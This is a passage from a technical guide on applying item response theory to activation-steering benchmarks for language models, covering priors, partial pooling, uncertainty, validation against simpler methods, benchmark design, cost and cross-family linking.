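Σ [y·ln P + (1 − y)·ln(1 − P)],

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and P comes from the steering equation.

Maximising this sum alone can give infinite estimates. If an input fails in every run at doses 0 and 1 and succeeds in every run at dose 2, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated slope is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the same problem for discrimination when an input perfectly separates the models that pass from those that fail. An input that every model passes also gets an estimated difficulty of minus infinity.

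A *prior* prevents this by specifying how plausible each value is before the data arrive. The analyst adds the logarithm of the prior to the log-likelihood, so an extreme slope must improve the fit enough to outweigh its low prior probability. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for difficulty and a log-normal prior for discrimination.

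A normal prior on k allows negative values, which represent anti-steering. A log-normal prior is reasonable for discrimination on an ordinary benchmark, but it would rule out anti-steering because it allows only positive values.

A prior can also be too strong for the data. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted data from about 100 language models. They found that the prior dominated the two- and three-parameter fits when they used variational inference, a fast approximation to a full Bayesian analysis, and they switched to estimating the single most probable set of parameter values. A simple test is to double the width of each prior and refit. If the ranking of models by susceptibility changes, the data don't determine it.

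### Partial pooling

The analyst also has to decide how much one input's estimate should depend on the others. Estimating every slope separately leaves each one noisy, while using one slope for all inputs hides the differences. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that weights each input's own estimate by its precision:

pooled slope = (m/SE² + μ/σ²) / (1/SE² + 1/σ²).

Here m is the input's own slope, SE is its standard error, μ is the average slope over inputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the true slopes.

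Inputs X and Y from the earlier worked example had slopes of 2.2 and 0.78, with standard errors of about 0.53 and 0.55. If slopes across inputs average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, pooling moves the two estimates to 1.8 and 1.2. X then looks about 1.6 times as responsive as Y, instead of 2.8 times. If Y's starting point stays the same, its half-effect dose falls from 3.8 to 2.5. That change comes entirely from the other inputs, so a report should give both the pooled and unpooled figures.

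In a hierarchical model, μ and σ are estimated along with the other parameters. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for abilities and item parameters, giving each group a normal distribution whose mean and spread have their own priors.

The normal distribution suits slopes that form one cluster. Tan and colleagues found datasets whose slopes form two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. A single normal distribution would then pull the negative slopes towards a mean between the clusters and make inputs on which steering backfires look harmless. The analyst should plot the unpooled slopes first and use a mixture of two distributions if they form two clusters.

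### Uncertainty in susceptibility and the half-effect dose

Susceptibility, s, is the ratio of a model's gain per unit of push to that of a reference model, so errors in either estimate affect it. If a model gains 2.0 ± 0.1 per unit of push and the reference gains 1.0 ± 0.1, then s is 2.0 with a standard error of about 0.22, mostly from the reference. An error in the reference shifts every other model's s in the same direction. Setting the geometric mean of all the s values to 1 instead spreads this error over the models.

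The half-effect dose is harder to summarise because it is a ratio whose denominator, the slope, can be close to zero. Takayama and Shimizu had the same problem with the difficulty parameter, which also has the slope in its denominator. They warn that a single question with a slope near zero can dominate an average difficulty. On high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated slope of exactly zero.

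A better method is to draw several thousand sets of parameters from the fitted distribution and calculate the half-effect dose for each. For input Y without pooling, about 8% of the draws would have a slope of zero or less, in which case more steering never helps. The report should give that percentage, along with the median and an interval for the half-effect dose. The mean is useless because a few draws with tiny slopes can make it arbitrarily large.

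### Five models and thousands of inputs

An exam usually has many more people than questions. On the Chilean mathematics test, each question's difficulty was estimated from tens of thousands of answers. A steering study might have five models and 2,000 inputs, which is enough to measure each model precisely on those inputs but provides very little evidence about each input.

Under the Rasch model, an input's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models pass it. If five models each answer every input once without steering, that number is between 0 and 5, so the 2,000 inputs can have at most six different difficulty estimates. Without a prior, the estimates for inputs that no model or every model passes are infinite.

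In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, and the error in ability fell with the square root of the number of items. Going from 100 models to 5 would make the item errors about 4.5 times as large if the rule held at that size, but the smallest sample they simulated had 25 models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

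Steering each model at several doses adds more rows of data than independent respondents, because a model that misreads a question at dose 0 will probably misread it at dose 1 as well. Suppose five models are each tested at seven doses, giving 35 rows, and a model's deviations from the expected result on an input have a correlation of 0.8 between any two doses. For estimating difficulty, the 35 rows are then worth 35/(1 + 6 × 0.8), or about six independent respondents.

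Extra doses improve the estimate of how one model's log-odds change on one input, but they provide no evidence that another model would respond the same way. Repeated runs at one dose reduce sampling noise, but they also provide no evidence about other models. Takayama and Shimizu therefore treat all of a model's answers as a single cluster when they calculate standard errors for item parameters. A steering study should likewise put all of a model's doses and repetitions in one cluster.

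Different models can also be near-copies of each other. Land and Bikel (2026) chose the 114 models in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* so that no two had patterns of correct answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. Five sizes of one model family might not meet that criterion.

More inputs don't help with claims about models in general. Even if five models are known to have susceptibilities of exactly 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, the 95% interval for the average susceptibility in the population they came from runs from 0.6 to 1.4.

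When there are few models, a rubric can supply the difficulties, as in the work of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, but these need checking against the models' behaviour. NIST's *New Report* describes an analysis of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the models' answers.

### What the two safety studies found

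Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how stable item parameters are, using far more models than a steering study would have. They randomly split the language models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter item response model to each, and checked whether the 25 inputs with the highest discrimination in one half also had high discrimination in the other. Averaged over ten splits, these inputs kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, so their high estimates were mostly due to chance.

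With a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. This is good evidence for using priors, but retention alone can't show that a prior is right, because a prior strong enough to give every input the same discrimination would score 100%.

On several benchmarks, the curve with both a floor and a ceiling fitted the data less well than the curve with only a floor. The first curve includes the second as a special case, so its best fit cannot be worse, and the search must have failed to find it. That search involved up to about 5,000 parameters and 170 language models. Land and Bikel did fit floors and ceilings with 114 language models, but they first estimated the abilities from a restricted item response model and then fitted each item separately, with limits on its parameters. A steering study that includes a ceiling on success should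 estimate one for each concept rather than for each input.

Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82 models on six safety benchmarks. They used item parameters to select short tests and checked how well the results reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 questions, only 19 models remained for calibration. Adaptive selection, which chooses each question to be as informative as possible, gave a rank correlation of 0.82 after 3,000 questions, while random selection passed 0.90 with about 556. On a set of biology questions, also with 19 models for calibration, adaptive selection reached 0.90 with 78 questions and random selection reached 0.86. Adaptive selection can therefore work with few models, but an evaluator can't assume that it beats random selection.

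Both studies calibrated their items on unsteered models, so neither estimated susceptibility, potency or responsiveness. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters are specific to the set of models used to estimate them. Parameters from unsteered models may not hold once a steering vector has changed how a model answers.

Responsiveness is probably harder to estimate than difficulty because, like discrimination, it is a slope. Dhar and colleagues compared item parameters across 11 language versions of the same mathematics questions. On a scale where 1 means all languages rank the items identically, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model. If slopes in a steering study are equally unstable, k may not carry over from one set of models to another even when b does.

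### Simulations and residuals

Before trusting a fit, the analyst should check that the method can recover known parameters with the planned design. The analyst chooses a value for every parameter, simulates answers from five models at seven doses, fits the equation and compares the estimates with the chosen values. About 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the chosen value.

This test is easy to pass, because the analyst fits the same equation that generated the simulated data. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares item response models with averages on simulated data from 8 to 12 systems, and acknowledges that its data favour methods that model difficulty. The analyst should also simulate data that break the assumptions, for example with effects that level off or with two clusters of k. If the ranking of models by s changes, it depends on those assumptions.

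Residuals are the differences between observed and predicted success rates. Averaging them at each dose shows whether the curve has the right shape. If the true effect levels off, a straight line in log-odds will typically predict success rates that are too low at middle doses and too high at the highest. The analyst should average the residuals separately for each model and for inputs with high and low starting points, because opposite errors cancel in an overall average.

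A *person-fit* statistic checks the pattern of a model's answers and flags a model that fails easy inputs while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied one to models steered by a system prompt that told them to behave with maximum caution. The prompts raised the estimated tendency to refuse harmful requests by a median of 1.69 in log-odds. With two of the three wordings, the statistic flagged only about 20% of the prompted runs, not far above the 10% it flags among unprompted models by design. Most of these runs looked like those of an ordinary, more cautious model, as they would if the prompt had only raised θ. It flagged seven runs out of ten with the third wording, which added an incentive. This suggests that only some prompts act like a shift in θ, though there were only 10 or 11 runs for each wording.

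### Reliability diagrams and log loss

A *reliability diagram* tests predictive calibration. The analyst groups the predictions, for example putting those between 60% and 70% together, and plots each group's average prediction against its observed success rate. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. A group of 100 independent answers with a true success rate of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so small departures from the diagonal could be due to chance.

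Analysts have to test predictions on answers they did not use for fitting. Spagliardi and colleagues compared predicted and observed success rates for each item and found typical errors of 0.01 to 0.04, but they point out that this isn't an out-of-sample test of calibration. It is also an easy test to pass, because each item has its own difficulty parameter, which maximum likelihood sets so that the predicted number of successes equals the observed number.

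Good calibration isn't enough either. If steering succeeds 90% of the time on half the inputs and 10% on the rest, predicting 50% for every input is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the inputs where steering usually works from those where it usually fails. *Log loss* penalises this. For each answer, it is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the outcome that occurred. Predicting 50% for every input gives an average loss of 0.69, while predicting the correct 90% or 10% for each input gives 0.33.

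Different parts of the equation need different held-out data:

| Left out of the fitting | Still available | What a good prediction supports |
|---|---|---|
| All steered answers to some inputs | Their unsteered answers | The starting point predicts the steered result |
| All answers at some doses | The other doses | The curve has the right shape |
| Most answers from one model | A small sample to estimate its θ and s | b and k carry over to a new model |

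Leaving out random single answers is much easier, because the same model's answers to the same input at neighbouring doses remain in the data.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used held-out models to decide how many traits their benchmarks measured. Their results, converted to log loss per answer, were 0.416 with one trait, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four. These results and their factor analysis support three traits over one, though they consider only "at least two" to be robust. The AIC, a standard criterion calculated from the fitted data, improved with every added trait, so it could not have shown how many traits to include.

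### The comparison with simpler methods

The steering equation should have a lower log loss on held-out data than three simpler predictions. One is the plain average for each model and dose. Another is the same average calculated separately for each concept. The most demanding is a mixed-effects logistic regression, in which the dose has an average effect plus an adjustment for each model and each input:

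logit P = β₀ + uᵢ + wₘ + (β + vᵢ + xₘ)·d.

The input is i and the model is m. The terms u and w adjust the starting point, and v and x adjust the slope. This regression already separates difficulty from the effect of steering and lets inputs respond differently to it. The only difference from the steering equation is that this regression adds v and x to the slope, while the steering equation multiplies s by k.

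The difference is clearest on inputs where steering backfires. Suppose model B is twice as susceptible as model A, and both receive the same prompt.

| Gain in log-odds per unit of dose | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input (k = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Backfiring input (k = −0.5) | −0.5 | −1 if effects multiply, +0.5 if they add |

On inputs where steering backfires, the more susceptible model moves further in the wrong direction if effects multiply, but may move in the right direction if they add. A study could hold out model B's steered answers on these inputs and check which prediction is more accurate.

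Published results for unsteered models suggest that item response models may have only a small advantage over simple methods. When Spagliardi and colleagues selected items at random, rankings by estimated ability and by plain score matched the full-benchmark rankings almost equally well on most of the benchmarks they tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed-effects regressions for AI benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, these regressions gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals but more assumptions.

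Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, predicted answers to new questions by combining several latent abilities with a numerical representation of each question's text. Their method ranked models on a given question better than the plain average and a Rasch-type model did across the 11 task types. Whether it beat an ordinary logistic regression on the same text representation depended on the task. When they trained it on one type of task and tested it on another, its predictions of which questions a model would get right were often close to chance. They measured how well the predictions ranked the outcomes, which doesn't test whether the probabilities were right.

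No published study appears to have made this comparison for steered models. With five models, the analyst can leave out each one in turn and get five differences in log loss. If the two methods were equally good, the steering equation would have the lower loss in all five cases about once in 32 tries, so a lower loss in three of the five is no evidence in its favour.

If the mixed-effects regression predicts results for held-out inputs, doses and models as well as the steering equation does, the equation isn't worth fitting, and the regression's slopes are the better summary. If the per-concept average also predicts as well, the differences between inputs don't help prediction and the average is enough. If the steering equation predicts better on held-out doses but not on held-out models, it is useful for choosing a dose for the models already tested, but its b and k don't carry over to new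 ones. Even if the equation clearly predicts better on every test, susceptibility can't be separated from potency when each model has its own vector.

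## How should a steering benchmark be designed?

The steering equation, logit P = θ − b + s·τ·k·d, has five unknown parameters, and an analyst can estimate each one only if the data contain the right comparison. A *crossed* design, in which every model answers the same inputs over a full range of doses, provides most of these comparisons.

### The parts of the design

Running each input without steering gives its starting point, θ − b. The steered runs need doses both below and above the half-effect dose, because it is hard to estimate where the curve will cross 50% from a success rate that only rises from 2% to 20%. Few studies have had such data. Of the 25 pairs of dose ranges in an earlier study of chat and agents, only one met Pinto's rule for fitting a curve. Half-effect doses vary widely between models, so each model's dose range should be chosen from a pilot on a few inputs. The highest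 dose should stay below the point at which the text breaks down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest two signs of breakdown: the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, or its output hardly depends on the prompt.

Negative doses separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of disturbing the model. For example, an input might have log-odds of 1.0 without steering, 2.5 at dose 1 and −1.1 at dose −1. The effect of direction is half the difference between the steered values, or 1.8. The steered values average 0.7, and the drop of 0.3 from the unsteered value is the effect of disturbance, which is the same whichever way the vector points.

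Negative doses also reveal vectors that work in the opposite direction from the one expected. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) tested whether vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge could make two models less sycophantic. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B when added, but in Qwen 3 32B when subtracted.

Random vectors of the same length provide another measure of disturbance, but one per model is not enough. Kelkar and colleagues used ten. In Qwen, these lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91 between vectors, so a single random vector could easily have shown no effect or twice the average. The effects of the three main role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average in Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

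Because a steering vector exists in only one model, the benchmark also needs interventions that are the same for every model, such as three system prompts of increasing strength. These let the analyst separate how susceptible each model is to prompts from how potent each prompt is. The analyst should construct all the vectors by the same method and express their doses in a common unit.

A benchmark should present each multiple-choice question in both answer orders. Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A, so Kelkar and colleagues asked each of their 300 questions both ways. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders cancels the preference for a letter. Steering can change that preference, so the benchmark needs both orders at every dose. If the log-odds are unavailable, the experimenter also has to sample several answers per condition to estimate the success rate on a single input.

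The examples used to build a vector, the inputs used to choose its layer and dose, and the test inputs should not overlap. Small overlaps are easy to introduce by mistake. Kelkar and colleagues built their comparison vector from different surveys than the one they tested on, and tuned the doses on separate questions within each random split. But they chose each dose by combining several splits, and 12% to 15% of the test questions in a split also appeared in another split's tuning set. The effect of this overlap is unknown.

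Finally, some inputs should stay the same in every edition of the benchmark. These anchor inputs put later models and new inputs on the original scale, provided that the anchors have the same item parameters for all models.

### Where the information lies

An evaluator learns little from a response whose outcome was almost certain. *Fisher information* measures how much a response contributes, on average, to the precision of an estimate. For a response y (1 or 0) with success probability P, the log-likelihood is y·ln P + (1 − y)·ln(1 − P). Its derivative with respect to the log-odds is y − P, and the variance of that derivative, P(1 − P), is the information. The information is highest when P = 0.5 and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) points out. The standard error of the log-odds after n responses is about 1/√(n·P(1 − P)).

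| Success rate | Information per response | Standard error after 100 responses | Responses needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.0 | about 2,500 |

Inputs reach 50% at different doses, so the most informative dose differs from input to input.

Estimating the slope requires a different dose. If the analyst already knows the starting point, a response at dose d adds d²·P(1 − P) to the information about the slope. The d² appears because the slope is the change in log-odds divided by the dose, so a given error in log-odds produces a smaller error in the slope when the dose is larger. An input that starts at log-odds of −2 and gains 1 per unit of dose reaches 50% success at dose 2, but the best dose for estimating its slope is about 3.4, where it succeeds 80% of the time.

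Usually both the starting point and the slope are unknown, so the information is a matrix instead of a single number. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses criteria from optimal experimental design to choose observations. One common criterion is to maximise the determinant of the matrix, which keeps the joint uncertainty small. If every response came from the half-effect dose, the determinant would be zero, because one dose can't determine a slope. The best design for a single input by this criterion splits the responses equally between two doses, with success rates of about 18% and 82%.

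Input X in the earlier worked example has a half-effect dose of 1.0 and a slope of 2.2, so these doses are 0.3 and 1.7. Input Y has a half-effect dose of 3.8 and a slope of 0.78, so they are 1.8 and 5.8. No single pair suits both inputs, so a benchmark that gives every input the same doses needs more than two.

### Adaptive choice of dose and input

In adaptive testing, a program re-estimates a model's ability after each response, chooses the most informative remaining item, and stops when the uncertainty is small enough. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) did this with a two-parameter item response model fitted to 102 language models. With ten items per benchmark, its predictions of a model's rank on a related benchmark were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an existing method of choosing items. For steering, the program would choose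 an input and a dose together.

The possible reduction in responses depends on how well the fixed doses already suit the input. For an input whose log-odds are −2 at dose 0 and rise by 1 per unit of dose, the two best doses would measure the slope as precisely as a fixed grid of −2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 27% fewer responses. If the log-odds start at −5 instead, the grid gives only a quarter as much information about the slope, so switching to the best doses would help much more. But those doses are about 3.5 and 6.5, and the text may be incoherent at 6.5.

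Adaptive selection can also fail because the fitted model is too simple. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested it on 287 runs of a data-analysis agent, using item parameters from 287 earlier runs. The test estimated each run's score on 519 questions from its answers to 100. Adaptive selection under a Rasch model barely reduced the average error, from 2.94 percentage points with random questions to 2.92. With a model that allowed several abilities, the error fell to 1.97. She and Lin nevertheless deployed fixed sets of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, because these were simpler to run.

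The danger is greater with steering because success can fall as the dose rises. In the earlier example, where success required both the concept and usable text, the success rate was 53% at dose 2, 26% at dose 3 and 5% at dose 4. A program that assumes a rising curve will respond to failures at dose 3 by raising the dose, which produces more failures and leads it to raise the dose again. The same happens if the program assumes that k is positive and steering backfires on the input.

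Adaptively chosen data may also make such errors harder to detect, since most responses come from doses where the program predicted a success rate near 50%. Different models answer different inputs, so their raw averages aren't comparable. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that adaptive subsets may no longer represent the full benchmark. A safer plan is to run every input on a coarse fixed grid of doses and use adaptive selection only for additional responses, with a ceiling on the dose.

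### How many inputs, wordings and runs to buy

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as questions, wordings and repeated runs. A *G-study* estimates the variance from each source, and a *D-study* uses these estimates to predict how precise the scores would be under other designs.

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) uses simulated ratings of 120 texts by three language models to show that adding models and wordings improves reliability more than repeating runs. Reliability, the share of variance in the final scores that reflects real differences between the texts, is 0.74 for one rating from one model with one wording of the instructions. Five runs with the same model and wording raise it only to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each raise it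 to 0.88. Repeated runs average out the randomness of sampling but not the quirks of the model and wording, which are the same in every run.

For steering, a D-study can predict the error in one model's average slope. If the results are to hold beyond the particular inputs and wordings tested, the variance of this average is

σ²(input)/N + σ²(wording)/W + σ²(input × wording)/(N·W) + σ²(sampling)/(N·W·R),

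where N, W and R are the numbers of inputs, wordings and runs. Suppose the four variances are 0.25, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.66. The last is the sampling variance of a slope from one answer at each of the six doses in the grid, for an input that starts at −2 and gains 1 per unit. The others are invented for illustration.

| Inputs | Wordings | Runs | Responses per dose | Standard error of average slope |
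|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 200 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 200 | 0.14 |

Four runs take four times as much compute as one and barely reduce the error. Replacing them with four wordings takes no extra compute and reduces the error by more than a third. The best choice depends on the variances, though. If the wording variance were 0.0025 instead of 0.04, the 200 inputs would be best, with an error of 0.09 compared with 0.10 for the four wordings.

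Real evaluations differ just as much in their main sources of variance. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of average scores on the MMLU knowledge benchmark. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44%, and its interaction with the items for another 17%. Repeated runs contributed little in either case. On MMLU, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design guided by a D-study at the same cost. Because the pattern varies, Messing recommends a small pilot study, limited to the factors that will vary in use since crossing every possible factor quickly becomes expensive.

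The wordings also have to describe the same task. One of Messing's MMLU wordings omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave one. Scoring these responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

### The cost of one design

A benchmark with 8 models, 10 concepts, 50 inputs per concept, 6 doses and 4 runs requires 8 × 10 × 50 × 6 × 4 = 96,000 responses, or 12,000 per model. If the answers are free text and a judge rates the concept and usability in separate calls, it also requires 192,000 judge calls. Even at this size, the design has no random vectors or shared prompts, and it uses only one wording and one answer order.

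The four identical runs are the best place to cut. The experimenter can instead collect two responses to each input at each dose, one in each answer order, and rotate four wordings so that each input appears in two of them. With the variances above, the standard error of a model's average slope falls from 0.22 to 0.15 with half as many responses. The savings pay for the missing controls:

| Part | Calculation | Responses |
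|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 8 × 10 × 50 × 6 doses × 2 orders | 48,000 |
| Shared system prompts | 8 × 10 × 50 × 3 strengths × 2 orders | 24,000 |
| Random vectors | 8 × 10 × 50 × 2 doses | 8,000 |
| Total | | 80,000 |

The experimenter draws ten random vectors per model and assigns each to five inputs per concept, which gives 50 responses per vector at each dose. Testing all ten on every input would require 80,000 responses for the random vectors alone.

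The cut makes single inputs harder to measure. The standard error of one input's slope in one model rises from 0.41 to 0.57, above the assumed standard deviation of 0.5 between inputs, so the analyst can't rank inputs by responsiveness within one model. If responsiveness is the same in all eight models and the models are about equally easy to steer, pooling them reduces the error to 0.20. If the analyst can see the log-odds, there is no sampling error, and one forward pass replaces each generated answer.

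Dropping uninformative inputs also saves money. Spagliardi and colleagues discard items on which nearly all models give the same result. But steering may still greatly change the results on an input that every unsteered model fails, so the experimenter should drop an input only if its results hardly vary both between models and between doses. Cutting models is worse, because variation between models is already hard to estimate. In Kishore's simulation with three models, the 95% interval for the variance in their severity ran from 0.02 to 4.1.

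Anchor inputs reduce the number of responses needed for later additions. A ninth model that answers only 20 anchors per concept needs 2,400 responses for the vector part instead of 6,000.

### A hierarchical benchmark

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduced SteerEval, which covers language features, sentiment and personality at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, a target might be to express autonomy. The middle level specifies how, for example through self-directed choice, and the narrowest requires a particular word, such as "self-authored". Each level of each domain has eight concepts, 72 in total, and each concept has 70 questions for building vectors, 5 for choosing the dose and 30 for testing. The researchers rewrote the questions so that their phrasing wouldn't suggest the concept.

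The tests covered three models, each without steering, with prompts and with vectors. On Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means vectors averaged 2.76 out of 4 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the narrowest, on a score combining concept, relevance and fluency. Prompts scored around 3 at every level.

Steering vectors score lower on narrow concepts partly because they are applied more weakly. For personality in Gemma, the chosen multipliers were between 3 and 7 at the broadest level, but 1 for seven of the eight narrowest concepts. If no multiplier makes the model write "self-authored", the tuning procedure will select one that does little damage, so the low score comes from weak steering. Xu and colleagues report examples in which stronger steering also failed, which suggests low responsiveness, but they show results across steering strengths for only some concepts.

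With response-level data, researchers could use SteerEval to estimate baseline tendency and input difficulty from the unsteered answers, and the steering effect at one dose. They could estimate half-effect doses only by assuming that the effect changes linearly with dose. All three models received comparable prompts, so the prompt results could also separate susceptibility from potency, though those prompts were not graded in strength. Testing one more dose on all the test questions would require 72 × 30 × 3 = 6,480 responses per method, so four more doses would require about 26,000.

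### A fixed dose for deployment

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, asked whether steering methods are reliable enough to deploy. For each model and method, they tried 9 or 14 multipliers on calibration data, chose the one with the best overall control, and kept it fixed in all later tests. A method then had to pass three gates:

1. Control: the average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered value, along with requirements on accuracy and stability.
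2. Usefulness: accuracy on general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 percentage points.
3. Robustness: under the worst of several changes to the prompt, the probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its usual value.

The first gate mixes a model's starting probability with the effect of steering. On refusal questions, difference-in-means vectors raised the average probability from 0.65 to 0.77 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.42 to 0.58 in Gemma-7B. These shifts are similar in log-odds (0.59 and 0.65). Llama failed because its gain was too small and its results too variable, while Gemma failed because its final probability was below 0.70.

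The robustness gate can reward a weak effect. When the researchers encoded the questions in Base64, a format that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols, the probability fell close to chance in both models, to 0.51 in Llama and 0.48 in Gemma. Llama failed because it kept only 66% of its usual value, while Gemma passed with 83% because its usual value was lower to begin with. A better measure would subtract the unsteered log-odds from the steered log-odds under the same encoding. The unsteered result would also show whether the model could still read the question.

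The final tests could support estimates of the starting points and of the steering effect at one dose. The calibration runs cover many doses, so their response-level data could also give each input a slope and a half-effect dose. These data still couldn't separate susceptibility from potency, because every intervention is a vector built inside one model.

Testing at a fixed dose can be right for a deployment decision, because a company that will use one vector at one dose needs only the success rate there. With 1,000 independent responses at that dose, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. If the company spread those responses evenly over six doses, the standard error at each dose would be up to 3.9 points. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a single dose doesn't show the trade-off across doses. The curve across doses is still useful for choosing which dose to test.

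### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per response. Each row should identify the model version, concept, input, wording, answer order, intervention, dose and run, and give the outcome, the judge's version and the log-odds if available. Refusals and unreadable answers need their own codes so that other analysts can decide how to treat them. If the generated text is harmful, it can be withheld and the rest of each record published. Pinto did this, and the main results can be recalculated from the released records.

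For each vector, the report should give the layer, the raw multiplier, the vector's length and the typical length of the activations, so that readers can convert doses to other units. It should also describe how the experimenter chose the doses.

Readers also need the success rate and the rate of usable text at every dose, for both the real and random vectors. The intervals around these rates should include variation between inputs and wordings, because intervals from repeated runs alone are too narrow. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing included variation between the software frameworks that ran the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

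Finally, a benchmark should report the mix of inputs behind its average success rate. If steering succeeds on 90% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones, the average is 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. A company whose users send 80% easy inputs should expect 78%, but can calculate this only if the benchmark reports the two rates separately.

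## Can susceptibility be compared across model families and concepts?

Comparing model families on the same concept, as in the claim that Llama models are easier to steer than Qwen models, requires inputs that work alike in all the families. The claim that formality is easier to steer than honesty instead compares concepts, usually within the same models, and needs a common unit, which is harder to find.

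### Linking families through anchor inputs

In psychometrics, *linking* means putting separate sets of results on one scale. Anchor inputs can link two model families only if each input has the same difficulty b and responsiveness k in both. One input that differs can reverse a ranking.

Suppose models A and B come from different families and receive the same system prompt, which has a push of 1. Model A has s = 2 and model B has s = 2.4. Four of the five anchors work the same way in both models, but the fifth moves only a third as far in model B as expected, perhaps because B's developer trained the model on many similar questions.

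| Gain in log-odds | Anchor 1 (k = 0.5) | Anchor 2 (k = 0.8) | Anchor 3 (k = 1.0) | Anchor 4 (k = 1.2) | Anchor 5 (k = 1.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Model B is 20% more susceptible, but its average gain is lower. Fitting s by least squares with the known k values increases the error. B's estimated s falls to 1.75 because the fit gives the most weight to the most responsive anchor.

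The ratio of B's gain to A's is 1.2 on four anchors and 0.4 on the fifth, which shows that the fifth is faulty. The median ratio, 1.2, is correct. But if three of the five anchors had the same fault, the median would be 0.4 and the two sound anchors would look biased. No calculation on the anchors alone can rule this out, so an evaluator needs many anchors of different kinds.

### Differential item functioning

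An input shows *differential item functioning* if it is harder for models in one group than for models in another group with the same level of the measured trait. A difference in average scores is not enough to show this, because one group may have more of the trait.

In the steering equation, an input can differ between families in its difficulty, b, or its slope, k. If only b differs, subtracting the unsteered log-odds from the steered ones removes the difference. If k differs, as it does for anchor 5, the subtraction doesn't help. Dhar and colleagues found less agreement between languages on slopes than on difficulties, so differences in k may also be more common.

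The usual search for such inputs has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's level of the trait from all the inputs.
2. For each input, compare the success rates of models from different families that have the same estimated level.
3. Set aside the inputs with large differences, estimate the levels again from the rest, and repeat.

With only two models per family, a strange result on one input may be a quirk of one model rather than of its family. The studies with enough models to check this properly have used unsteered models, so their results show how models behave before steering, not how they respond to it.

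### Close rankings depend on the choice of inputs

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, searched for family differences in five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. Each benchmark had answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models, and the families were Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Their equation was

logit P = η + bᵢ + δᵢ,f,

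where η reflects the model's abilities on the skills that item i requires, bᵢ is here the item's easiness, and δᵢ,f is the remaining advantage of family f on that item. For each item, the δ values sum to zero. The gap between the largest and the smallest measures how much the item separates the families.

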